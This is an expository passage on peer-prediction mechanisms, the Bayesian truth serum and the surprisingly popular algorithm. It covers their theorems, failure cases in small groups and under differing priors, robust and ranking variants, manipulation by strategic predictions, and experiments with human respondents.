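The general proof considers one colleague at a time. Because ȳₖ is a geometric mean, the information score is the average over colleagues of the logarithm of the answer's actual frequency divided by that colleague's prediction. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the factor by which hearing of one more signal corresponding to that answer would raise the probability that the colleague gives to the actual state of the world. Suppose the coin is fair. A colleague who saw heads predicted 1/6 for tails, and the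 actual frequency is 1/2, so the ratio is 3. The same colleague gave the fair coin a probability of 1/3, and hearing of a toss that landed tails would raise it to 1, which is also a factor of 3.

Choosing an answer is thus like choosing a piece of evidence to show each colleague, and the respondent earns more if the evidence moves the colleague toward the truth. This reward works as a logarithmic scoring rule. She does best if the colleague ends up with the beliefs she would hold if she knew both their signals, and showing her real signal produces those beliefs. The step from ratio to factor requires conditional independence.

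### What the theorems guarantee

Prelec proved three theorems for an infinitely large group. The first is that it is an equilibrium for everyone to answer and predict honestly, for any positive α. A respondent who believes the others are honest expects a lower score from lying.

The second theorem is that no equilibrium gives any respondent a higher expected information score than truth-telling does. Another equilibrium can give the same scores, however, such as one where everyone who sees tails says "heads", everyone who sees heads says "tails", and they all adjust their predictions to match. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that this is unavoidable in some settings if the organizer doesn't know the prior, because such an organizer can't tell swapped reports from honest reports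 about a coin that might always land tails.

The second theorem is about information scores, not total pay. The group's average information score always equals its average prediction penalty before α is applied. With α = 1 the two cancel, so participants' total scores sum to zero. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, point out that this holds for every set of reports, including dishonest ones. As with zero-sum peer prediction, neither collusion nor effort can therefore raise a group's total pay. A group that says "heads" without tossing the coin averages zero, just as an honest group does.

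If an organizer set α below 1, honest groups would average more than zero, but colluders could gain from bad predictions. If everyone agreed to say "heads" while predicting that only 1% would say it, each would collect an information score of 4.6 and lose only part of it to the prediction penalty. This agreement is not an equilibrium, since each member could gain by secretly making a better prediction, but members who trusted one another might keep to it.

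The third theorem covers the zero-sum case, α = 1. If everyone is honest, each respondent's total score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual distribution of signals, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. In the coin example, if the coin is fair, respondents who saw tails score 0.55 and those who saw heads score −0.55. The difference is log 3, because respondents who saw tails gave a fair coin three times as much probability as those who saw heads did.

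### Honest answers and correct answers

A sample question in Prelec's 2004 paper asks for the probability that humanity will survive past 2100. Ordinary scoring rules fail for such forecasts, as explained in the first section.

In a simplified example, suppose experts answer yes or no, and beforehand they consider every possible percentage of yes answers equally likely. Each expert then predicts that two-thirds of the panel will give the same answer they did. With α = 1, if 70% of the panel answer yes, each of them scores 0.25 and each of the others scores −0.59. These scores depend only on the panel's answers and predictions, not on which answer is correct.

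Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, distinguishes questions whose true answer depends on the person, such as how someone intends to vote, from questions with one true answer for everyone, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. For the first kind, the organizer wants only an honest and careful answer. For the second kind, a respondent can be honest but wrong, and the mechanism still gives her a reason to report her mistaken belief, so a low score is not evidence of lying. Weaver and Prelec compare this to a school test, where two students who disagree can't both be right but each does best by giving the answer he or she believes.

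The third theorem says that if the distribution of signals is enough to determine the correct answer, respondents with higher scores gave more probability to that answer. The condition holds for the coin, because a large group's tosses show whether it is fair. It would also hold for a panel of experts on human survival if each had separate evidence and "yes" were more common in worlds where humanity survives. But many of these experts have read the same few books and papers, so the split on the panel depends partly on how persuasive those works are, and a high score may only show that an expert anticipated their influence.

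### The need for large groups

The theorems assume so many respondents that no single one can noticeably change the frequencies. Kong and Schoenebeck call this assumption the method's biggest limitation. Lehmann gives a practical reason for needing many respondents: if a reviewer predicts that one colleague in 16 will recommend a manuscript, the organizer needs at least 16 reports to compare with the prediction.

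In small groups, the Bayesian truth serum can reward lying. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three respondents. The state of the world is good with probability 0.7, and a respondent's signal is high with probability 0.8 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An honest respondent who sees a high signal predicts that another respondent will answer "high" with probability 0.764, and one who sees a low signal predicts this with probability 0.339.

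Prelec's formula for finite groups compares each respondent with every colleague in turn and leaves out both of their reports. To avoid frequencies of zero, it adds one imaginary report of each answer. With three respondents, only one real report is left. If that report is "high", the calculated frequency of "high" is 2/3, less than the 0.764 predicted by the respondent who gave it. If it is "low", the calculated frequency of "high" is 1/3, less than the predicted 0.339. So "high" always looks less common than predicted and "low" more common, whatever signals the respondents received. A respondent with a high signal expects a score of −0.45 if she reports it and 0.30 if she lies. In an infinite group with the same prior, she would expect 0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying.

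The example shows that honesty isn't always optimal in expectation in very small groups, although Weaver and Prelec say in a footnote that it is. According to Witkowski and Parkes, the number of respondents needed depends on the prior. The method is meant for organizers who don't know the prior, so they can't be sure their group is big enough.

The original score also has no lower limit, which is another practical defect. A respondent who predicts 0% for an answer that anyone chooses receives an infinite penalty, so an organizer has to forbid predictions of exactly 0% and 100%.

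### The common prior

The respondents must share a prior, but the organizer doesn't have to know it. In the coin example, the organizer could recover it from the reports. Respondents who saw tails predict 1/2 for tails, and those who saw heads predict 1/6. The only prior probability of tails that fits both is 1/4, because 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/4.

A respondent whose prior differs from the others' may do better by lying. In the first section's example, one bent coin lands heads three times in four and the other one time in four. Her colleagues think the two coins are equally likely, but she has reason to be 90% sure that the organizer picked the one that favors tails. She sees heads, which lowers her confidence to 75%. She still expects most of her colleagues to see tails, and she knows that their predictions will be closer to an even split. If they are honest, she expects an information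 score of 0.10 from saying "tails" and −0.32 from truthfully saying "heads". An expert with strong views from earlier work who joins a panel of newcomers is in a similar position.

Weaver and Prelec doubt that the assumption holds in real surveys. They write that a belief about other people formed without reference to one's own opinion "probably has little psychological reality". They also note that people who give the same answer often make quite different predictions, which should not happen if they share a prior and reason the same way. An organizer can check the data for this, which Lehmann considers an advantage of the truth serum, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so.

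### When the same answer means different things

The theorems also assume that two respondents draw the same conclusion about the population if and only if they have the same honest answer. This can fail because people with the same answer draw different conclusions, or because people with different answers draw the same one. The second may happen when everyone already knows the frequencies. Left-handed people, for example, learn little from their own handedness about how many others are left-handed. If nobody learns anything from their own answer, the information scores are all zero. A later section describes how this affects disputes in which each side already knows how many people are on the other.

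The rule fails in the other direction if people give the same answer for different reasons. Some respondents may know more than others, or know that their tastes are unusual. Prelec's example is a survey of visitors to an art exhibition, a quarter of whom are experts. The exhibition is either original, with a prior probability of 25%, or derivative. Experts like original work 70% of the time and derivative work 10%. Laypeople like original work 10% of the time and derivative work 20%. Everyone knows these figures.

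If the survey asks only whether visitors liked the exhibition, a layperson who enjoyed it can expect a higher score by saying that she didn't. Her enjoyment suggests that the work is derivative, lowering the probability that it is original from 25% to 14%. Fewer visitors like a derivative exhibition (17.5%) than an original one (25%). She therefore expects "like", her honest answer, to be less common than the group predicts.

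Prelec's remedy is to also ask visitors which group they belong to. This gives four possible answers, such as "expert who liked it", and everyone with the same honest answer draws the same conclusion. The table gives expected information scores for both surveys, in natural-log units. The last two columns cover the survey that asks about expertise, where a lie can be about the opinion, the expertise or both.

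| Visitor | Says "like" | Says "dislike" | Honest, with group | Best lie, with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who liked it | 0.133 | −0.039 | 0.399 | 0.046 |
| Expert who disliked it | −0.059 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.058 |
| Layperson who liked it | −0.046 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Layperson who disliked it | −0.004 | −0.003 | 0.001 | −0.051 |

Honesty is best for all four kinds of visitor in the longer survey. For two of them the advantage is only 0.008, so a small error in their beliefs about the other visitors could reverse it. The remedy also requires the organizer to know which groups matter. In a panel on economic policy, the groups that matter might be defined by school of thought, country or type of data. Asking about all of these would multiply the number of possible answers, and Witkowski and Parkes note that predictions become harder for respondents as that number grows.

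These conditions affect what an organizer can honestly tell respondents. Prelec suggested that organizers skip the mathematics and assure respondents that truthful answers maximize their expected scores. Lehmann objects that this is true only if everyone else is honest and all the assumptions hold, which no organizer can guarantee in advance. He calls the practice the "intimidation method" and cites a 2019 study in which honest respondents did not maximize their expected rewards. In the shorter art survey, the assurance would be false for the layperson who enjoyed the exhibition. It would also be irrelevant to anyone who wants to influence the result, because Prelec's 2019 list of assumptions requires respondents to care only about their scores.

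### A robust version for three or more people

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version that works for any group of at least three, as long as the question has two possible answers. Respondents still give an answer and a vote prediction. To score Ann, the organizer takes two colleagues, Ben and Carla, and proceeds as follows:

1. Take Ben's prediction of how often people will say "high", and call it y.
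2. If Ann said "high", raise y by the smaller of y and 1 − y. If she said "low", lower it by the same amount.
3. Treat the adjusted number as a forecast of Carla's answer, and score it with the quadratic rule. A forecast of z earns 2z − z² if Carla says "high" and 1 − z² if she says "low".
4. Score Ann's own prediction against Carla's answer with the same rule, and add the two scores.

Under the quadratic rule, a forecast's expected loss is the square of its distance from the forecaster's true belief. Ann therefore wants the adjusted number to be as close as possible to what she would believe if she knew both her signal and Ben's. Ben's prediction includes his own signal but not hers. The combined belief is above y if her signal is high and below y if it is low, so an honest report moves the number in the right direction.

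In the earlier example where the original mechanism rewarded lying, Ben predicts 0.764 if he saw a high signal. Ann's answer moves this up to 1 or down to 0.528. If she also saw a high signal, the combined belief is 0.795, which is closer to 1. If she saw a low signal, it is 0.664, which is closer to 0.528. Over all the possibilities, when Ann has seen a high signal, she expects 0.79 from the adjusted forecast if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies. The total payment is always between 0 and 2, so nobody can owe money, and predictions of 0% or 100% cause no problems.

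The robust version still assumes a common prior, and it has its own uninformative equilibria. If everyone says "high" and predicts that everyone will, each person receives the maximum score of 2, while honest respondents in the example average about 1.6. The robust version is weaker in this respect, because the original is a zero-sum game in which empty agreement scores no higher than honesty. Mytsyk and colleagues classify the robust version as rewarding agreement and the original as rewarding surprise.

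Witkowski and Parkes offer a partial remedy for groups of four or more. The organizer secretly excludes one person at random, pays the others for their scores from a fixed budget and gives the excluded person whatever is left. The group's total pay is then constant, so the group earns exactly as much in the honest equilibrium as in any other.

With graded beliefs, the organizer can't choose the threshold for saying "high" under the robust version. Frongillo and colleagues found the same fault in the many-question rules, though the cause there is slightly different. In the form of the robust version they analyzed, where the adjustment has a fixed size, a respondent gains by saying "high" whenever her estimate of how many others will say it is above the estimate she expects from a colleague. In their main example, a respondent just below a threshold of 1 estimates 34% and expects a colleague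 to estimate 29%, so she gains by saying "high" even though the threshold calls for "low".

### More than two answers

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) proposes a simpler information score for questions with more than two answers. A respondent receives it only if her answer matches a colleague's, and the score is 1 divided by the frequency that the colleague predicted for that answer. A match therefore scores higher when the colleague expected the answer to be rare.

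In their example, the possible observations are 0, 1 and 2. A respondent who sees 0 thinks a colleague has a 30% chance of having seen 0, a 40% chance of having seen 1 and a 30% chance of having seen 2. If she were paid only for matching a colleague's answer, she would say "1". But a colleague who saw 1 predicts that 60% of respondents will say "1", so a match on "1" pays 1/0.6, and her expected payment is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. A colleague who saw 0 predicts 30% for "0", so her expected payment for the honest answer is 0.3/0.3 = 1. For "2", it is 0.6.

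This works if a colleague is most likely to have seen something when the respondent has seen it too. Radanovic and Faltings call this the *self-predicting* condition, and a diner reporting how quickly a restaurant served her probably meets it. If she was served slowly, she should expect more slow service than a diner who was served quickly would, even if she doesn't conclude that most people wait a long time. The condition can fail if a respondent believes that other people's observations are biased. Respondents must also share the same prior, as in the two-answer version.

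Radanovic and Faltings proved that a large class of mechanisms needs some restriction of this kind. If there are three or more possible answers and nothing limits how respondents update their beliefs, no mechanism that scores answers and predictions separately can make honesty an equilibrium. They also showed that even when the self-predicting condition holds, no payment based on answers alone works for every prior, so the mechanism also needs vote predictions.

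*Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) describes a later mechanism that handles small groups and more than two answers without extra assumptions about updating. It also extends to continuous signals if the prior is smooth enough. According to Prelec's 2019 overview, the mechanism penalizes differences between the predictions of people who gave the same answer. The penalty makes sense if the same answer implies the same inference. On a panel where this doesn't hold, the mechanism would also penalize respondents who agree for different reasons and honestly report different predictions.

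## How the surprisingly popular answer is found

In 2017 Prelec and colleagues showed that the truth serum's comparison of actual and predicted votes can also pick out the correct answer. Their surprisingly popular algorithm asks the truth serum's two questions, but the organizer uses the responses to choose an answer and doesn't have to pay anyone for them. For a yes-or-no question it works as follows:

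1. Each respondent votes yes or no.
2. Each respondent predicts the percentage of respondents who will vote yes.
3. The organizer takes the ordinary average of the predictions. If the actual percentage of yes votes is higher than this average, the answer is yes. If it is lower, the answer is no.

The result is a majority vote with a movable threshold. For example, the art professionals described in the first section expected so few votes for a price above $30,000 that this answer needed only about 25% of the vote to win.

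### Two questions with the same votes

Prelec and colleagues explain the method with two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most people say yes to both, which is right for Columbia but wrong for Philadelphia, because the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. Someone who knows only that Philadelphia is a large historic city will probably guess that it is the capital. Someone who says no to Philadelphia probably knows about Harrisburg, and also knows that many people don't.

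The paper gives a simple model of each question, in which ideal respondents reason by Bayes' rule. In the Philadelphia model, everyone starts with a 7/12 probability that yes is correct. Everyone also knows that 20 in 21 people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two in three if it were not. Philadelphia is not the capital, so two-thirds vote yes.

A yes voter treats her own vote as evidence and assigns a probability of 2/3 to yes being correct. She therefore predicts that the share of yes votes will be 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86%. A no voter assigns a probability of 5/6 to no being correct and predicts a yes share of 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or 71%. Yes voters outnumber no voters two to one, so the average prediction is 81%. Only 67% actually vote yes, so the surprisingly popular answer is no.

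In the Columbia model, everyone starts with a probability of 1/3 that yes is correct. Two-thirds would vote yes if Columbia were the capital, and one-sixth if it were not. It is the capital, so two-thirds again vote yes. This time the average prediction of the yes vote is only 42%, so yes is the surprisingly popular answer.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
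| Yes voters' confidence in yes | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes voters' prediction of the yes vote | 86% | 50% |
| No voters' prediction of the yes vote | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical for the two questions. Any rule that uses only these must return the same answer to both, and so gets one wrong. Majority voting returns yes for both questions, and so does weighting each vote by the voter's confidence. Choosing the side with the higher average confidence returns no for both. Averaging everyone's probability that yes is correct gives exactly 50% for both.

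### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Prelec and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Suppose an organizer has infinitely many ideal respondents and knows exactly how common each signal is among them and what probability people with each signal give to each answer. Even then, any answer that nobody has completely ruled out could be correct.

The proof shows how to construct, for any chosen answer, a situation in which that answer is correct and the data look the same. This is possible because the data don't show how common respondents expected each signal to be before they received their own. The proof sets these expectations by dividing the observed frequency of each signal by the probability that people with that signal give to the chosen answer, then scaling the results so that they sum to 1.

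The recipe reproduces both models from the votes and confidences in the table. With yes as the correct answer, it gives (2/3)/(2/3) = 1 for yes votes and (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 for no votes, so the expected frequency of yes votes is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, as in the Columbia model. With no as the correct answer, it gives (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 for yes votes and (1/3)/(5/6) = 0.4 for no votes, so the expected frequency of yes votes is 2/(2 + 0.4) = 5/6, as in the Philadelphia model.

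The missing number can be calculated from the vote predictions, as in the truth serum's coin example. If p is the frequency of yes votes that respondents expected at the start, then for Philadelphia p × 6/7 + (1 − p) × 5/7 = p, which gives p = 5/6. The Columbia predictions give p = 1/3. In both models, the algorithm amounts to checking whether the yes vote exceeded this initial expectation. A yes vote of 67% is below the 83% expected for Philadelphia but above the 33% expected for Columbia.

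The theorem applies to a single question about which the organizer knows nothing. It does not rule out methods that use other information, such as respondents' records on many earlier questions.

### Why the correct answer gets more votes than predicted

Prelec and colleagues proved that, on questions with two possible answers, ideal respondents underestimate the vote for the correct answer unless everyone votes for it. The Philadelphia model, in which the correct answer is "no", illustrates the proof's three steps.

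1. *The correct answer gets more votes than it would get if it were wrong.* One-third of respondents vote no, and only 1/21 would do so if Philadelphia were the capital. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these shares, 7, is the factor by which hearing of one no vote raises the odds that no is correct. The odds are 5 to 7 at the start and 5 to 1 after a no vote. The factor is greater than 1 because people who vote for an answer give it more probability than people who don't, and the initial probability is an average over both groups.
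2. *Every prediction lies between those two shares.* A respondent who doesn't know whether Philadelphia is the capital averages the two shares, weighting them by her own probabilities. Yes voters predict that 14% will vote no, and no voters predict 29%. Both figures are between 5% and 33%.
3. *The average prediction is therefore too low.* The actual no vote is 33%, the top of the range, so the average prediction can reach it only if everyone is already certain of the truth. With two answers, the vote for the wrong answer must fall short of its prediction by the same amount, so only the correct answer is surprisingly popular.

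The common prior assumption is needed for the two shares, since respondents must agree on how the vote would split in each case and be right about it. If they overestimated how many people have heard of Harrisburg, they could predict a no vote of more than 33%, and the algorithm would return yes. They can start with different probabilities that Philadelphia is the capital, because any weighted average of 5% and 33% lies between the two. The algorithm can therefore handle more disagreement about starting probabilities than the truth serum, which can reward a respondent for lying if their prior is unusual.

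The proof uses conditional independence in two places. It lets a respondent average the same two shares whatever her signal is, and it ensures that the no vote in a large group settles at 33%. If a popular quiz show had just told its viewers that Philadelphia was the capital, the no vote could fall below every respondent's prediction. A later section covers such common shocks.

Votes must also depend on the evidence. In the first section's example of a wrong unanimous vote, the organizer picked the heads-coin nine times in ten, and every respondent voted for it whatever the toss showed. Ideal respondents would predict that unanimity, so no answer would be surprisingly popular. The theorem allows a voting threshold other than 50%, which can solve this problem. If respondents vote for the heads-coin only when they are more than 90% sure of it, those who saw tails will vote for the tails-coin,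 because they are only 75% sure of the heads-coin. When the tails-coin is in play, it then gets 75% of the vote against an average prediction of 35%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer.

An organizer who doesn't know the prior can get such votes by asking respondents whether the evidence raised or lowered their confidence in an answer. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, give the example of a hiring committee whose members say whether an interview made them more inclined to accept the candidate. A member whose inclination to accept rose from 10% to 30% answers yes, even though she would still reject the candidate.

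### Imperfect predictions and small groups

Real respondents may not average over both possibilities. Prelec and colleagues considered respondents who predict the vote only for the possibility they think more likely. In the Philadelphia model, this would raise the average predicted yes vote from 81% to 86%, and the algorithm would still return no.

Other respondents may find it too hard to predict the vote and answer 50%. Such predictions move the result toward the majority's answer, and if everyone gave them, the algorithm would be the same as majority voting. In the Philadelphia model, it would return to the wrong majority answer if more than 46% of the voters on each side predicted 50%. The paper suggests encouraging respondents to consider whether they are in the minority, and telling them who else is taking part. It also suggests that asking about confidence first may lead people to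 confuse their confidence with the vote they expect, but it reports too little evidence to recommend any one procedure.

The proof assumes an infinite number of respondents. A small sample may happen to contain too few no voters, so the algorithm would wrongly answer yes to the Philadelphia question about 10% of the time with ten ideal respondents and about 1% of the time with 30. Prelec and colleagues also simulated thousands of questions with randomly chosen priors and vote shares. Ideal respondents were right 75% of the time individually and 86% by majority vote. The surprisingly popular answer was almost always right in large groups.

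### More than two answers

When a question has three or more possible answers, several of them can get more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues therefore use a different measure, the *prediction-normalized vote*. For answer k it is

V(k) = x̄ₖ Σᵢ (yₖᵢ / yᵢₖ).

- x̄ₖ is the fraction of respondents who voted for answer k.
- yₖᵢ is the average prediction for answer i among people who voted for k.
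- yᵢₖ is the average prediction for answer k among people who voted for i.

The sum runs over all the answers, including k itself, for which the ratio is 1. The method selects the answer with the highest V. In the Philadelphia model, people who vote no predict that 5/7 of the votes will be yes, and people who vote yes predict that 1/7 will be no. The value for no is therefore 1/3 × (1 + 5) = 2, and the value for yes is 2/3 × (1 + 1/5) = 0.8.

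By Bayes' rule, the sum equals 1 divided by the frequency that respondents initially expected for answer k. V(k) is therefore the actual vote for k divided by its initially expected vote. This ratio is proportional to the probability that k's voters give to the correct answer, whichever answer that is. Those who voted no give the correct answer a probability of 5/6, and those who voted yes give it 1/3. The first probability is 2.5 times the second, just as V is 2.5 times as high for no (2) as for yes (0.8). The organizer can thus identify the best-informed group without knowing the correct answer, and adopt the answer that group chose.

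This works only under an extra condition, which is that people who vote for an answer give it more probability than anyone else does. There must also be exactly one signal for each answer. Prelec and colleagues give a counterexample with three answers, which could be three possible diagnoses of a patient:

| Doctors who vote for | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
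| A | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Suppose the correct diagnosis is A. The doctors who vote for B have ruled out C, so they give A more probability than the doctors who vote for A do. They are the best-informed group, but they still think B is slightly more likely than A. B therefore gets the highest prediction-normalized vote, and the method returns the wrong diagnosis. An organizer who has only votes and predictions can't tell that the condition has failed, because checking it requires the doctors' probabilities.

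Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, construct a similar case in which the three groups assign probabilities of 40%, 45% and 44% to the correct answer. A wrong answer again has a higher prediction-normalized vote than the correct one. Choosing the answer whose average probability exceeds expectations by the most also fails in this example.

Sometimes nobody votes for the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues describe three coins, each equally likely to be the one in play. Coin A lands heads two times in three, coin B lands tails two times in three, and coin C is fair. A respondent who sees heads thinks A is most likely, and one who sees tails thinks B is. If C is in play, it gets no votes, however many people take part.

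The solution is to ask for more information. Each respondent reports the toss, a probability for each coin and a prediction of the other tosses. For each coin i, the organizer can then calculate how often it lands heads relative to tails:

[P(i | heads) / P(i | tails)] × [P(heads | tails) / P(tails | heads)].

The first bracket compares the probability that people who saw heads give coin i with the probability that people who saw tails give it. The second compares how likely each group thinks it is that another person saw the opposite side, and it equals 1 in this symmetrical example. People who saw heads give A a probability of 4/9 and those who saw tails give it 2/9, so A's ratio is 2. The ratio is 1/2 for B and 1 for C. The reported tosses split evenly between heads and tails, which matches only C.

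The 2017 paper showed by example that this approach should work for any number of answers and signals. Prelec and McCoy (2022) proved this formally in *General identifiability of possible world models for crowd wisdom*. Their proof derives the initially expected frequencies of the signals from the predictions, as in the calculation of 5/6 for Philadelphia.

The general method requires respondents to report their evidence, or "signals", separately from their conclusions. That is easy with coins, but an economist who has read hundreds of papers on carbon taxes can't easily put that evidence into one of a few categories. Chen and colleagues argue that if respondents understood the signals well enough to do this, it would be easiest to ask them directly how common each signal would be under each answer. Their own method asks only for beliefs about the answers and about the average belief, so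 it doesn't need signals. It also tolerates some correlation between respondents, so a later section describes it.

### The best answer given the available evidence

According to the theorems, the algorithm finds the correct answer if the respondents' combined evidence is enough to determine it. Prelec and colleagues point out that when evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. They recommend making this explicit in the question. For example, a question about whether the global temperature will rise by more than a certain amount would begin "Given current evidence, is it more likely or not that".

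Suppose everything known about a question comes from one experiment, and experiments of this kind point to the truth four times in five. Each expert has a vague impression of the result, and most have misunderstood it. If their impressions are independent given the result, the surprisingly popular answer can reveal what the experiment found, even though the majority is wrong about it. But that answer will still be wrong about the question one time in five, and adding more experts won't help, since they all rely on the same experiment.

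With the new wording, the question is about what the evidence supports, which a large panel may be able to determine. The change also makes the answer harder to check. If the temperature rises less than the panel expected, the panel may still have correctly judged the evidence it had at the time. Anyone who bases a decision on the result still has to judge how reliable the evidence is, because the algorithm doesn't measure that.

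### How respondents can manipulate the result

A respondent who wants a particular answer to win can predict that few people will vote for it, which lowers the average prediction that its vote share has to exceed. In a Philadelphia panel with 20 yes voters and 10 no voters, a yes voter who predicts 0% instead of 86% lowers the average prediction by 2.9 percentage points. This has almost as much influence as a second vote, since each vote adds 3.3 points to an answer's share. If six of the yes voters do this, the average prediction falls from 81% to 64%, and yes wins because its share of the vote is 67%.

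The truth-serum payments that Prelec and colleagues suggest as a defense would make this costly. If the predictions have the same weight as the answers, an honest yes voter on this panel loses 0.11 points for the error in her prediction of 86%. If she predicts 1% instead, she loses 2.44 points. The organizer decides how much money a point is worth, but the payment will deter only respondents who care more about the money than about the result.

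Schoenebeck and Tao developed a defense that needs no payments, for groups that vote on two options and care which one wins. They divide a hiring committee into members who will support the candidate regardless, members who will oppose the candidate regardless, and open-minded members whose preference depends on the candidate's quality. The procedure is as follows:

1. Members say which group they belong to. Open-minded members also say whether the interview made them more or less inclined to accept the candidate.
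2. Open-minded members predict the share of favorable responses, including those of the committed supporters.
3. The organizer enters a prediction of 0% for each committed supporter and 100% for each committed opponent.
4. If more than half of the committee is committed to one side, that side wins. Otherwise the committee accepts the candidate if the actual share of favorable responses is higher than the median prediction.

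Committed members gain nothing by lying about their predictions, because the organizer has already entered the numbers that help them most. Using the median instead of the average keeps these extreme numbers from deciding the result. For example, suppose 20% of a large committee are committed supporters, 20% are committed opponents and 60% are open-minded. Strong and weak candidates are equally common, and strong candidates make a good impression in 80% of interviews, compared with 30% for weak ones. Open-minded members then predict a favorable share of 60% after a good interview and 45% after a bad one, and the median must be one of these two numbers. The actual share is 68% for a strong candidate, which is above both predictions, and 38% for a weak one, which is below both, so the committee makes the choice that its majority would make if it knew the candidate's quality. Schoenebeck and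 Tao proved that, in a large committee, no group of members can gain more than a negligible amount by lying together.

The guarantee requires everyone to know how many members are committed to each side, and on many expert panels nobody knows this. Schoenebeck and Tao proved that without this knowledge, no mechanism that treats all members alike can both be safe from such coalitions and reliably choose what the majority would want. This is because committed members can pretend to be open-minded. Suppose a weak candidate never impresses an open-minded member, and a strong one impresses one in six. If a third of the committee are hidden supporters and half of them claim to be impressed, a weak candidate also gets favorable responses from one-sixth of the committee. The organizer can't tell this committee from an entirely open-minded one that has met a strong candidate.

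### Extending the method to rankings

Some questions require a ranking, such as ordering several policies by how many lives each would save. The prediction-normalized vote could treat every possible ranking as a separate answer, but four items can be ranked in 24 ways and ten items in more than 3.6 million. Respondents would have to predict how common each ranking will be, and the organizer would need many more respondents than there are possible rankings.

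*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing two items at a time. Four items form only six pairs, and each pair has two possible answers, so the organizer can use the simple version of the algorithm. Respondents either name their top item or rank all the items. They then predict other people's responses, again by naming one item or giving a ranking, so they don't have to give any percentages. Combining the two kinds of vote with the two kinds of prediction gives four formats. The study also includes two formats without predictions for comparison.

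The algorithm still needs a number to compare with the vote, so the organizer has to convert each predicted order into a percentage. Hosseini and colleagues do this with two parameters, α (above 0.5) and β (below 0.5). For a pair of items a and b, the conversion depends on the respondent's own vote:

| Respondent's vote | Predicts that a comes first | Predicts that b comes first |
|---|---|---|
| a above b | α | 1 − α |
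| b above a | 1 − β | β |

Each entry is the share of respondents that this respondent supposedly expects to put a above b. If the single item she predicts is neither a nor b, the organizer enters 1/2. If the single item she votes for is neither a nor b, the organizer ignores her report for that pair.

In one of their sample questions, people compare the populations of several countries, including Vietnam and the United Kingdom. Vietnam has more people. A worked example with two unnamed items would fit this pair. In it, 40% of respondents choose the correct order, and everyone predicts that the wrong order will be more common. With α = 0.65 and β = 0.4, those who chose the correct order predict that 35% of respondents will choose it, and the rest predict 40%, for an average of 38%. The correct order wins because its actual share of the vote, 40%, is higher than the average prediction.

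The result depends heavily on α and β. With α = 0.55 and β = 0.45, the average prediction in this example would be 45%, and the wrong order would win. Hosseini and colleagues chose the values that gave the smallest errors on 15 questions with known answers, five from each of three subjects. The original algorithm needs no such questions. An organizer who wanted to rank policies whose effects nobody can observe would have to take the values from questions with known answers and assume they also suit the policy question.

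The pairwise results can also contradict one another, for example by putting Vietnam above the United Kingdom, the United Kingdom above Kenya and Kenya above Vietnam. To find the top item, Hosseini and colleagues choose the one that wins the most comparisons and break ties at random. To assess a whole ranking, they count the pairs in the wrong order, which doesn't require consistent results. An organizer who needs a consistent ranking would have to add a rule for resolving contradictions.

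For longer lists, *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) has respondents vote and make predictions about only some of the items. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) describes how an algorithm then finds the order within each small set of items and combines these orders into one ranking with an ordinary voting rule.

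## How the methods have performed with human respondents

Researchers have tested with human respondents whether payment schemes such as the Bayesian truth serum change what people report, and whether rules such as the surprisingly popular algorithm come closer to the truth than an ordinary vote. A method's success at one of these tasks is not evidence that it will succeed at the other.

### Claiming to recognize things that do not exist

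An incentive for honesty is hard to test because an experimenter usually can't tell an honest answer from a lie. Weaver and Prelec addressed this by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized. Twenty-four of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognize one was lying, careless or mistaken.

The researchers told some participants that a scoring method invented by an MIT professor rewards honesty, and that the top-scoring third would each get $25. In the other groups, a random third got $25, and the instructions asked for honest answers. To tempt people to exaggerate, the researchers also offered some groups 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. The table shows the average share of items that participants claimed to recognize.

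| Group | Real items | Invented items |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for honesty | 58% | 20% |
| Plain request, 10 cents per claim | 71% | 42% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% |
| Truth serum, 10 cents per claim | 57% | 14% |

The truth serum reduced false claims by about a third without the 10-cent temptation and by two-thirds with it. In the truth-serum groups, claiming to recognize an invented item earned an average information score of about −1, and admitting ignorance earned about 0.3. In the group that had only the temptation, false claims would have scored slightly higher than admitting ignorance under the same formula. This fits the theory, which guarantees that honesty earns the highest expected score only when other people are honest.

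Participants in this experiment saw no scores until the end, so they may have responded to the promise rather than the payments. In a second experiment, 117 students saw what they had earned after each of 60 items. The control group claimed 24% of the invented items and the truth-serum group 13%. With a bonus of 25 cents per claim, the figures were 55% and 16%. In the truth-serum group with the bonus, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points during the survey, which suggests that people learned from the payments.

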